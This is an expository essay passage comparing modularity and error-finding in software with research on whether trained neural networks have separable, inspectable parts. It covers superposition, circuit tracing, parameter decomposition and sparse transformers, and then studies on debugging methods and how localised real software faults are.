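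Julian Newman, a computer scientist, thinks philosophers have mistaken the result of bad practice for something unavoidable. *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* (Newman, 2015) argues that the holism is best explained by a failure to use established methods of software engineering, rather than by the nature of complex modelling or the habits of climate science. Newman says that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", because its modular structure helps people find and correct their errors. He accepts that nobody can check every path through a large program, but says that nobody needs to if the software is well architected.

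Newman's main evidence is a 2011 study by Li and others of a large commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. Defects that spanned more than one component took over 20 times as many changes to correct as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next. Newman also reports in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (2015) that 80% of these multi-component defects were in 20% of the components, which tended to remain problematic from release to release.

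The study supports Newman's claim that good boundaries make faults much easier to correct. It gives less support to the idea that professional methods would get rid of opacity, because the system was a professional product and still had trouble spots after 17 years. Newman could reply that those components weren't well architected, but if "well architected" just means that people can find the faults, his claim is true by definition and is no evidence of how many real programs meet the standard.

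Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, object that good software engineering creates opacity of its own. Parnas's method hides information, so a programmer who uses a module doesn't know how it works, and hardly anyone can relate a program to what happens physically in the machine. They take the relevant elements in Humphreys's definition of opacity to be the steps that justify a result. Nobody can survey all of these steps for most computer simulations, however well programmers have divided the simulations into modules.

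But an engineer can look up what a module hides. Durán and Formanek themselves say that someone who already knows how a half-adder (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) works may take its result as justified without following its steps again. In the same way, an engineer can study a larger part, such as the module that stores lines of text, satisfy herself that it works, and then rely on its interface until a fault gives her a reason to reopen it. This meets Newman's standard, though not the stricter definition.

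Durán and Formanek mainly ask whether scientists may trust a simulation's results. They think scientists may if the simulation is reliable, and they list four sources of evidence for reliability: checks of the program against its mathematics and against observations, agreement among different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. As an example of agreement among models, they cite a comparison of two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy. Some of this evidence, like the independent checks that Doboszewski and Elder discuss, may show that the results are wrong but not which module to correct. Lenhard and Winsberg doubt that anyone can identify that module.

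In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin (2023) argues that climate scientists do sometimes succeed in diagnosing errors despite the complexity of their models. He suggests that they may have a working knowledge of how the models behave that they can't fully put into words, much as Naur's factory programmers relied on years of experience to trace faults. If so, a newcomer may find a model much harder to analyse than its regular users do. O'Loughlin recommends that climate scientists say in advance which errors they expect and compile a list of known types.

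Another test comes from recent models that gave inappropriate values for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) examines whether scientists can identify the cause and correct such models piece by piece, or whether Lenhard and Winsberg's holism rules this out. One way modellers can separate the parts is to run the atmosphere module by itself, with observed sea temperatures in place of the ocean module's results. If the error is still there, the ocean module can't be its only source. This narrows the search, but it doesn't reveal errors that cancel out inside the atmosphere module, and it may miss problems that appear only when the two modules interact.

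### When can programmers repair lost modularity?

Programmers can often restore lost modularity in code, as Mozilla's redesign demonstrates, but how much they can restore depends partly on why the modules are connected. If two modules depend on each other because a programmer took a shortcut, another programmer can remove the connection without changing what the program does. In a climate model, the ocean and atmosphere modules are connected because oceans warm the air and winds drive currents, so removing the connection would make the model wrong. Modellers can still specify exactly which quantities the modules exchange, which makes the code easier to inspect even though the ocean's behaviour depends on the atmosphere's.

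Cost limits the repairs too. A team that spends months reorganising a program may have nothing new to offer customers, and may break behaviour that people rely on. Newman's comparison of defects suggests that the work can eventually pay for itself, but a company may prefer to leave the program disorganised, especially if it expects to replace it soon.

When programmers decide to untangle a program, they can start from the names in its source code. Even a global variable has a name, and a simple tool can list every line that mentions it. An engineer can go through 10,000 global variables, find the ones that only one module uses, and move them into that module. The compiler will then usually reject any line elsewhere that still uses them. The work is slow, but she can do it one variable at a time and tell how much remains. The tools that computed Mozilla's propagation cost also relied on most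 dependencies being written down in the source code. Researchers who measure modularity in trained networks have to start from weights, which have no such names.

Some connections between modules don't appear in the source code. In languages such as C, a mistake in one module can make it overwrite memory that belongs to another, even if neither mentions the other. The second module may fail long afterwards, although its own code is correct. An engineer would not find the problem by reading a list of variables or by testing the second module separately. But people can reduce the danger by switching languages, as Sumner did when he moved Bun to Rust.

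## Do trained networks contain parts that can be inspected separately?

The people who design a neural network divide it into parts. A transformer, for example, has two kinds of layer, which *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes by function. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so the network can use an earlier word when it predicts the next one. Feed-forward layers process the information at each position separately. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and a feed-forward layer contains neurons, each of which combines its weighted inputs into a single number.

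These parts have exact borders, and an engineer can record every number that enters or leaves a head. But the designers don't assign a job to any head or neuron, so training may spread one job over several heads, and one head may contribute to several jobs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model with six heads in each attention layer. They divided the attention weights into pieces with specialised roles, such as looking back at the previous word, and found that the pieces typically spanned more than one head.

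In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), developers adopted this design mainly for efficiency, since the model uses only some of its weights on each token. Training normally sets the weights of both the router and the experts, so nobody assigns decimals to one expert and French to another. One expert might handle some of both if that reduced the loss.

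### Three features in two dimensions

When researchers at Anthropic first examined single neurons in language models, they could interpret some immediately, but Amodei writes that the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a feature can be a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, and doesn't need a neuron of its own.

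Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record whether a text contains a date, a Bible verse or a price. It can give each feature its own direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's direction and adds the results:

```
directions:   date (1, 0)   verse (−0.50, 0.87)   price (−0.50, −0.87)

reading
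present            activations     date   verse   price
date               (1, 0)           1.0    −0.5    −0.5
date and verse     (0.50, 0.87)     0.5     0.5    −1.0
all three          (0, 0)           0       0       0
```

If the text contains only a date, the date reading is 1 and the others are negative. A layer that treats negative readings as zero gets the right answer. If the text also contains a verse, the date and the verse each cancel half of the other's signal, and if all three features are present, the signals cancel completely. The arrangement therefore works well only when the features rarely occur together. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so a language model can represent many more concepts this way, with occasional interference.

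Inspecting the two numbers one at a time, like two variables in a program, would show that the first responds to all three features. Choosing different axes wouldn't help, because at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, and there are three features. Testing the features separately also becomes unreliable, because the date reading passes a test on texts without verses but fails when a verse appears. Global variables cause the same trouble in software, but a programmer can find where one is used by searching for its name.

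### The first measurements

Superposition makes it hard to find modules by looking at single neurons, but a network might still contain them. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked only at the connections between neurons, much as the comparison of Linux and Mozilla looked only at dependencies between files. They used an algorithm to divide each network's neurons into 12 groups. For each group, they calculated the share of its neurons' total connection strength that came from connections to other groups, then added up the 12 shares. A low total means neurons are connected mostly to others in their own group.

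Uneven weights can produce some grouping by accident, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer many times and repeated the measurement. Six well-known image classifiers were reliably more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. Medium-sized networks trained to classify small photographs usually did not meet that standard unless their training included both dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, and pruning, which removes the weakest weights. An earlier paper on the same measure, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

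A cluster of connections also needn't perform a recognisable task. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from the task instead. They froze the weights of a trained network and gave each weight a switch that could keep or remove it. They then trained the switches on one task, with a penalty for every weight kept. The remaining weights are the part of the network that the task needs.

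In one experiment, a network had to add two pairs of numbers, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. A programmer would write one addition function and call it twice. The network learned two separate ones:

| Weights in use | Correct on *a* + *b* | Correct on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those kept for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| All except those kept for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |

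This is very modular in one sense, because an engineer could study either adder while ignoring the other. But she would learn little about the second from studying the first, and the second might go wrong on different numbers. Csordás and colleagues found the same lack of reuse in a second type of network, and concluded that sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on whether the operations were the same. They suggest that routing different data to one shared module is hard to learn because the same weights have to move the data and transform it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that researchers studying language models have also found many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, as well as different procedures for slight variations of one task.

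Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used switches to test whether networks divide a task into steps. In one task, three of four pictures showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the network had to find the picture that broke the rule. The network might have learned "inside" and "touching" separately, or only a template for the combination. To find out, the researchers looked for the weights that detect "inside", removed them, and checked whether the network could still detect "touching".

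Lepori and colleagues often found separable parts for individual steps of a task, but some results were mixed. One image network that had to combine "touching" with the number of shapes seemed to have a small, separable part for "touching", while its handling of number was more diffuse. They also repeated the search on networks with random weights, and three of their results were no different from those of the random networks. This control is important because choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training and may create a module. Their method also requires a researcher to specify in advance which steps to look for.

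### Modules in large language models

The networks in these studies were small or did only one job. Han and colleagues tested six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose the domains because neuroscientists associate each with a different network in the human brain.

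For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They multiplied the change in each neuron's activation between the two problems by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron, which estimates how much the neuron matters. The 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task overlapped by an average of 12.9% with those for another task in the same domain, compared with 3.0% for a task in a different domain. Han and colleagues then disrupted these neurons by giving them their activations from the other problem in the pair:

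| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is good evidence against Boiten's claim that a network's structure has no meaningful relation to its functions. The neurons seem to respond to more than the difference in vocabulary between tasks about physics, which mention objects, and tasks about people, which mention feelings. GPT-2, an older model that also represents such words but can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the broad division between language and everything else.

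Still, these parts are much less separate than software modules. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain mostly depend on different neurons, and the models kept most of their social reasoning after losing the neurons that supposedly mattered most for it. The parts are also very large, so knowing which neurons matter for arithmetic doesn't tell an engineer how the model does arithmetic, just as finding the right folder in Bun's source code doesn't tell her how the code works.

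The borders between modules can also depend on the researcher's settings. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of a model with three billion weights into groups that language models could summarise as recognisable skills. With ten groups, one was "Algorithmic Programming". With 20, that group split into several, including one for analysing and debugging code. Both divisions may be useful, but neither is a definitive list of modules like the one a programmer could get from a program's file directory.

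### When does selection produce modules?

Programmers divide software into modules partly because they can't keep a whole program in mind. Gradient descent has no such limit, so if it produces modules, they must have another cause. Two experiments with simulated evolution suggest possible causes. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) evolved small circuits to solve logical problems. With a fixed goal, the circuits usually weren't modular, but when the goal kept switching between problems built from the same sub-problems, they evolved a separate part for each sub-problem. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed but also selected for networks with less wiring, and this too produced modular networks.

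Filan and colleagues pruned their networks partly because of the second idea. Pruning made the neurons in simple networks more clustered, but it didn't make small image networks with a more specialised design any more clustered than shuffled versions of themselves. The researchers also tried tasks that divide naturally. Some networks were given two handwritten digits side by side and had to output the last digit of their sum, so it would help to process the halves separately. Relative to shuffled versions of themselves, these networks were more clustered than networks that were given two examples of the same digit and only had to identify it.

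A language model's training resembles Kashtan and Alon's changing goals in some ways. One sentence may require grammar and the next arithmetic. In Han and colleagues' example, predicting the next word of a detective novel may require logic, an understanding of motives and some knowledge of how bullets travel. If the same neurons handled all of these, an update that improved one skill could damage the others. Separate neurons would reduce this interference. Han and colleagues didn't vary the training to test their explanation, so it remains a plausible guess.

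If the explanation is right, training should favour modules that don't interfere with each other, whether or not people can understand them. The network with two adders fits this expectation, because separate adders don't interfere with each other. Nothing in the training penalised the duplication, although it would make written software harder to maintain.

### From features to circuits

Since trained modules come without labels, much recent research looks for smaller and more readable parts. One method, the sparse autoencoder, is meant to undo superposition. Researchers record a model's activations on very many texts. They then train a second network to learn a long dictionary of directions and rebuild each list of activations by adding up a few of them. In the example with two numbers, a dictionary of three directions could recover dates, verses and prices if they rarely occurred together.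 People or another AI model then label each direction by looking at the texts on which it is active. Amodei mentions features for "genres of music that express discontent" and for hesitating, whether literally or figuratively.

The dictionaries are incomplete. Amodei says the 30 million features Anthropic found in one commercial model are only a small fraction of the total, since even a small model may have a billion concepts or more. The features also don't rebuild the activations exactly. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with a version rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training computation.

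There is also no single correct dictionary of features. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that features can split, so what looks like one part under some settings becomes several under others. These methods therefore give no standard way to divide a model into a small set of reusable mechanisms.

A list of features also doesn't explain how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced a method for working this out. The first step is to train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input. In the paper's version, a feature at one layer can contribute to the output of several later layers. The transcoder then takes the place of the feed-forward layers, which produces a replacement model made of readable features.

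Researchers then run one prompt through the replacement model and build an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer. The documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, describes error nodes in these graphs, which represent whatever the features failed to reproduce. To test a graph, researchers change a feature's value and check whether the model's output changes as expected.

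Amodei gives the example of a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows a "Dallas" feature activating a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". A reader can follow these steps as easily as a few lines of code. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others joined Anthropic in reproducing and extending the work, so the evidence doesn't come only from Anthropic.

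But the graph describes one run on one prompt, much as a debugger might list the functions a program called during one run. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers can also calculate connections that should hold for every prompt, but these are so noisy that researchers have to return to single prompts for a clear picture. The original method also took the attention patterns as given. Kamath and colleagues extended it to explain them, but Gao and colleagues say the resulting circuits are usually not simple, because the attention heads' functions overlap. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the best replacement model chooses the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. When it chooses a different one, an engineer has less reason to think the graph describes the original. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing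 circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

### Dividing up the weights

A second line of research tries to divide the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed splitting all of a network's weights into components that add up to the original, with only a few needed for any one input. The components took up a lot of memory, since each was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method cheaper by splitting each table of weights into very simple tables, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. A table with four weights shows how this can work:

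```
whole table      piece 1      piece 2
  3   1           2   0        1   1
  1   1     =     0   0    +   1   1

input (1, −1)     (2, 0)   =   (2, 0)  +  (0, 0)
input (0, 1)      (1, 1)   =   (0, 0)  +  (1, 1)
```

The first piece doubles the first input. The second adds the two inputs and puts the sum in both outputs. An engineer could delete the second piece without changing the result for the input (1, −1), because the sum is zero, or delete the first without changing the result for (0, 1), because the first input is zero. Neither piece corresponds to a single entry in the original table, since the 3 is made up of 2 from the first piece and 1 from the second.

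The table can be split in many other ways, and most would require both pieces for nearly every input. Bushnaq and colleagues search for a split that requires few pieces for each input. They train a second network to estimate how much each piece matters for each token of a text. They then weaken or remove the pieces estimated not to matter, and adjust the split until the model's output stays nearly the same.

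They remove pieces in random combinations and also in the combination that does the most damage. Otherwise they could miss two pieces that cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to a result and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both might look idle. Removing only one reveals that they were active all along. (Lenhard and Winsberg's climate modellers have the same difficulty with errors in the clouds and the ocean.)

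The model in this experiment had four layers and 67 million weights. Its tables split into about 10,000 active pieces, of which processing a token required 205 on average (about 2%). This challenges Boiten's argument that every computation uses the whole network. All the weights take part in the arithmetic, but most may make little difference to a particular answer.

The qualification matters, because the 205 pieces don't fully reproduce the model. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the reduced versions with the model at earlier stages of its training:

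| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The last column makes the results look worse than the loss does, since models improve slowly late in training, but those slow improvements may include much of what people want explained. The result also depends on how long researchers search for the most damaging combination. When they searched for 20 steps, the text still made some sense. After 160 steps, the measured difference from the original model's predictions was about 30 times larger. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good division needn't survive every possible attack, but this leaves open how much it should survive.

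The second network estimates which pieces matter, but it isn't a readable explanation of when each piece is needed. The settings that Bushnaq and colleagues list for it imply more than 400 million weights, about six times as many as the model they were explaining. Researchers can still check its estimates by removing pieces.

### Networks with most of their weights at zero

Developers can train a network to be less tangled from the start. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

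They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they fixed as many neurons and other small parts as they could at their average values while the model could still do the task. The parts left unfixed formed circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

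The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark the model produces. Source code for this task would be organised in much the same way.

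Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to fail to close a nested list properly. Their test confirmed this, and the same trick also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. An engineer similarly reads the decimal function and predicts that it will fail on 9.11 and 9.9.

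*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. However, one weight can belong to several circuits and do something different in each.

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and explaining each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things.

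This drawback would matter less if researchers could use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside ordinary models, with a translation between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test. These are early results from four-layer models, but they suggest that the two kinds of network may work in similar ways.

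### Stated interfaces and discovered parts

Gao and colleagues' quote detector looks much like a function in a program, but it differs in what counts as an error. A function that a programmer had named `is_quote` would be wrong if it returned "true" for an apostrophe. If the neuron responded to an apostrophe in some untested text, the researchers' description of it would be wrong instead, because nobody had required the neuron to detect only quotation marks. Gao and colleagues checked whether the parts of this circuit kept the same meaning across all their training data, and found that some did and some didn't.

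A software module has a stated interface, so other programmers can rely on it and report a bug if the module doesn't match it. Researchers who discover a part in a network have a hypothesis about what that part has done so far. The hypothesis may be very good, and the prediction about long lists shows that it can hold for new inputs. But further training could change what the part does without violating any specification.

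The rest of the network may also change its behaviour when researchers test a part. Quanta Magazine describes cases of "emergent self-repair", in which other components took over the function of a part that researchers had switched off. The test would then make the part look less important than it normally is. In ordinary software, other code takes over from a deleted function only if somebody wrote a backup.

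Programming languages can also enforce part of an interface. Many compilers reject a program if one module uses another's private data or passes a number to a function that takes text. In an ordinary transformer, any later layer can read any feature in the shared list of activations, as if every variable were global, so researchers who have found one use of a feature can't assume they have found them all. Even in the sparse model, the main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit accounts for only nine.

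The contrast is less sharp in practice, because code doesn't always do what its interface states. The decimal function is supposed to return the larger of two numbers, but sometimes it doesn't. A compiler could check that the function receives text, but wouldn't detect that "9" has no decimal point. Programmers also come to rely on behavior that an interface doesn't specify. If a module happens to return names in alphabetical order, other modules may depend on that order, and a later improvement that changes the order will break them even though the module still conforms to its interface. In a language such as C, a memory error in one module can also corrupt another module's data, regardless of the interface between them.

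So an engineer who relies on a module without reading its code is also trusting a hypothesis about how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. But she can settle the question by reading the code, then decide whether to correct the code or the description. Researchers can do something similar with Gao and colleagues' smallest circuits, but for a feature from a large commercial model, they can usually only collect more examples.

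Developers can also train a network to be more modular. Filan and colleagues penalised connections between groups of neurons in a small digit classifier, which made it more clustered with little loss of accuracy. Other researchers, cited by Han and colleagues, trained a mixture-of-experts model so that its experts specialised in a brain-like way. Its reasoning performance stayed about the same, and it became easier to interpret and steer. Gradient routing also aims to make networks more modular, by directing what they learn from chosen examples to chosen weights.

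Some boundaries within a trained network are as strict as those a compiler enforces. If a weight is exactly zero, no information passes through that connection. If a router doesn't send a token to an expert, that expert has no direct effect on the token at that layer. An engineer can check both conditions without knowing what any neuron represents, and these guarantees hold even for untested inputs.

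But a border of this kind limits only where information can go. A software interface also specifies what the information means, so a programmer can use a module without opening it. The programmer who writes the module defines that meaning. In a network, somebody has to train the part towards a stated meaning and then test whether it worked, or set its weights directly, as Tracr's compiler does for small programs. Developers who need a reliable comparison of decimals can avoid the problem by letting the language model call a correct function in ordinary code. That function can have a stated and tested interface, but the model still has to call it when needed and pass it the right digits.

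## When code fails, does the cause lie in one place?

The decimal function is easy to repair because it has only seven lines to search. In a larger program, a repair is easy only if the cause lies in a small part of the code and an engineer has a way to find it.

### Debugging the decimal function

Suppose the organisers of *Singer 2024* had used the function to rank the singers, and their results page put Chanté Moore's 13.11% above Sun Nan's 13.8%. An engineer first reproduces the error by calling the function with "13.11" and "13.8". It returns "13.11" every time. She then steps through it in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program after each line and displays the stored values:

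```
a_whole, a_rest = a.split(".")      "13" and "11"
b_whole, b_rest = b.split(".")      "13" and "8"
int(a_whole) != int(b_whole)        false, since both are 13
int(a_rest) > int(b_rest)           true, since 11 > 8: returns "13.11"
```

Python has done exactly what the code says, so the debugger doesn't mark any line as wrong. The engineer has to notice that the 8 stood for eight tenths before the split and counts as a whole 8 afterwards. She removes the split and compares decimal values instead:

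```python
from decimal import Decimal

def larger(a, b):
    """Return the larger of two decimal numbers, given as text."""
    return a if Decimal(a) > Decimal(b) else b
```

Deleting `int` twice from the old last line would also have corrected this result. So it is debatable whether the fault was in the splitting or in the comparison, but either way it was within a few lines. (Whether other parts of the program relied on the old behaviour is a separate question.)

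If the page had been right a month earlier, the engineer could instead have searched the change history using a method called bisection. If the team had made 1,000 changes since then, she would test the version halfway through to find out which half contained the change that broke the page, then repeat the process on that half. Each test halves the remaining changes, so about ten tests are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

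Bisection might lead the engineer to a change that has nothing to do with comparing numbers. Suppose a colleague had tidied the results page by dropping zeros at the end of a number. Before that change, Sun's share reached the function as "13.80", and the function correctly ranked 80 above 11. The function had always been faulty, and the tidying only exposed it. The engineer can still say which piece of code is wrong, because the function is supposed to handle any two decimals.

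### What the search methods assume

Bisection works if the program went from right to wrong only once in the period searched, and if each version gives the same result every time the engineer tests it. Bisection finds a change, which may contain hundreds of lines.

Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt proposed, usually searches the input. If the ranking fails on a file of 64 singers, the method removes part of the file and runs the program again. It keeps any smaller file that still fails, and stops when removing any remaining piece would make the failure disappear. Here it would end with two singers, on 13.11% and 13.8%. The method assumes that a small part of the input is enough to cause the failure and that an automatic test can recognise the failure. It doesn't identify the faulty line, but two numbers are much easier to trace in a debugger than 64.

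Program slicing does search the code. Weiser's *Program Slicing* (1984) described how to divide up a program automatically by analysing its data flow and control flow. Data flows from one statement to another if the second uses a value that the first stored. Control flow determines which statements run, and in what order. An engineer chooses a result, such as the name at the top of the page, and the tool works backwards to find every statement that could have affected it. These statements form the slice. In Gallagher and Binkley's tutorial, also called *Program Slicing*, a slice is a program that the engineer can run. The slice for the name would leave out the code that displays the singers' photographs.

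Programmers do something similar without a tool. *Programmers use slices when debugging* showed experimentally that people debugging unfamiliar programs routinely group statements by data flow, even when the statements are scattered through the program. Slicing can therefore handle a cause that is large or spread out, but it assumes that causes travel only along data flow and control flow, and that a tool can work out both from the source code.

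Other tools compare runs that fail with runs that succeed. One, Tarantula, ranks the parts of a program by how often each kind of run passes through them. Its ranking wouldn't help much with the decimal function, which can follow the same path whether its answer is right or wrong. These tools also tend to assume that each fault occupies only one or a few lines.

### How small are real faults?

Lucia, Thung and colleagues (2012), in *Are Faults Localizable?*, tested that assumption on 374 real faults in three Java programs: a JavaScript interpreter, a compiler and a search library. They compared the code before and after each repair and picked out the faulty lines by hand, ignoring changes such as renaming and re-indenting.

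| Size of the fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| One line | 33% |
| At most ten lines | 83% |
| One method (a function in Java) | 44% |
| One file | 73% |
| At most two files | 88% |

Lucia and colleagues concluded that many faults are not localizable, since two-thirds involve more than one line. That is a fair criticism of tools that expect a single faulty line. But the programs had between about 49,000 and 88,000 lines, so a fault of ten lines is still a tiny part of them, though the largest fault covered 957 lines. A bigger problem for locality is that the faulty lines were often far apart, so an engineer who had found one might still have had to search for the others.

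The compiler accounted for 290 of the 374 faults, and it had a higher share of small faults than the interpreter. Only 59% of the interpreter's faults fitted within ten lines. When it was unclear which lines were faulty, Lucia and colleagues marked only one or a few, which also makes faults look smaller. The most severe faults weren't noticeably larger than the rest, but there were only 12 of them.

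More recent studies measure the size of repairs. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, compared repairs of all kinds of bug in the core of the Linux operating system with repairs of concurrency bugs, which appear only when several activities overlap in a particular order:

| Average per repair | All bugs | Concurrency bugs |
|---|---|---|
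| Files changed | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Functions changed | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Separate places changed | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Lines added | 11.4 | 21.1 |
| Lines removed | 6.6 | 9.9 |

A few very large repairs may have raised these averages. A repair can also be bigger than the fault, as when the engineer replaced five lines of the decimal function when deleting one word twice would have been enough. Even so, the typical repair seems to involve several nearby places. *Fixseeker* (2025) examined repairs of security holes in several programming languages. Repairs in more than one place clearly outnumbered repairs in a single place in each language, by more than seven to one in Python and Go.

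When a repair changes several places in the code, those places can still be close together. *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025) looked at bugs whose repairs changed more than one place, and found 244 whose changes were all in the same file. For 140 of these, the repair changed only two places. At the other extreme, one repair to jsoup, a library for handling web pages, changed ten places in five files.

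### Memory that the wrong line changes

When code shares data, the cause of a failure takes longer to find. In a program with thousands of global variables, such as Toyota's throttle software, a wrong value could have come from almost anywhere in the code. But an engineer can set the debugger to pause whenever a suspect variable changes, and then read the line that changed it.

Memory corruption is worse because the responsible line may not mention the variable at all. Suppose a C program stores four scores in a row, with the number of the winning singer next to them:

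```
location     100      101      102      103      104
holds        score    score    score    score    winner
```

C counts from zero, so the four scores are `scores[0]` to `scores[3]`. If a programmer writes `scores[4] = 9` by mistake, the program may put the 9 in location 104 and so change the winner. A slice that followed only the names of variables would miss this statement.

An engineer can trace the failure back to its cause by following memory locations instead of variable names. Tools such as Valgrind watch a program's use of memory as it runs and can often report a bad write when it happens. Programmers rely on these tools. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Lu, Park and colleagues (2008) noticed that many reports of memory bugs credited them, but saw no mention of an automatic diagnosis tool in the concurrency bug reports they studied.

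### When the cause is an order of events

Many programs run several sequences of instructions at once, called threads. Lu and colleagues studied 105 concurrency bugs in four large programs: the MySQL database, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser and the OpenOffice suite. One of the MySQL bugs needs only three steps:

```
thread 1    A: check that a status text exists
            B: if it does, print it
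thread 2    C: clear the status text

A, B, C     prints the text, then clears it
C, A        finds no text and prints nothing
A, C, B     crashes
```

None of these steps is wrong by itself. The programmer assumed that nothing would happen between A and B, so the failure comes from the order of events and not from any single line.

The number of possible orders grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Two threads of 100 steps each can interleave in about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways. But Lu and colleagues found that they could reliably trigger 92% of the 105 bugs by controlling the order of at most four uses of memory, and that 101 of the bugs involved no more than two threads. Four of the 200 steps can be chosen and ordered in about 1.6 billion ways, few enough for a computer to test. Most of these bugs therefore have a small cause, but it is the order of a few steps rather than a place in the code.

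Concurrency bugs can still be very hard to find. One Mozilla developer, who worked on the program all day, saw a certain bug only once a day. In another case, the programmers gave up trying to reproduce the failure and submitted a fix based on a guess that turned out to be wrong. Bisection and delta debugging don't help much here, since both need a failure that an engineer can reproduce. Gong and colleagues report that only 7.5% of the 200 Linux concurrency bugs they examined came with a way to reproduce them. More than a quarter appeared only when a hardware signal interrupted the program at the wrong moment. Concurrency bugs lasted an average of 1,258 days before anyone fixed them, compared with 765 days for Linux bugs in general.

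Engineers found many of these causes anyway. Lu and colleagues say that programmers diagnosed many bugs simply by reading the source code, and the reports for 29 of the 57 Mozilla bugs don't mention any information from debugging tools or crash records. Being readable is an advantage of code that doesn't depend on faults being small or failures being repeatable, because a programmer can see that C might come between A and B without having watched it happen.

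All these studies count only bugs that somebody explained or repaired, so they leave out the most troublesome cases. Lu and colleagues, for example, deliberately chose reports that clearly explained the cause. The true share of failures with small, findable causes must therefore be lower than these figures suggest, though nobody knows by how much.

### Small changes and large effects

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988) that changing a single bit in a program "can have the most drastic consequences". Most familiar machines behave more like a violin, which sounds slightly out of tune if the player's finger is slightly out of place. Dijkstra argued that computing has no meaningful measure of change by which small changes have small effects, and never will.

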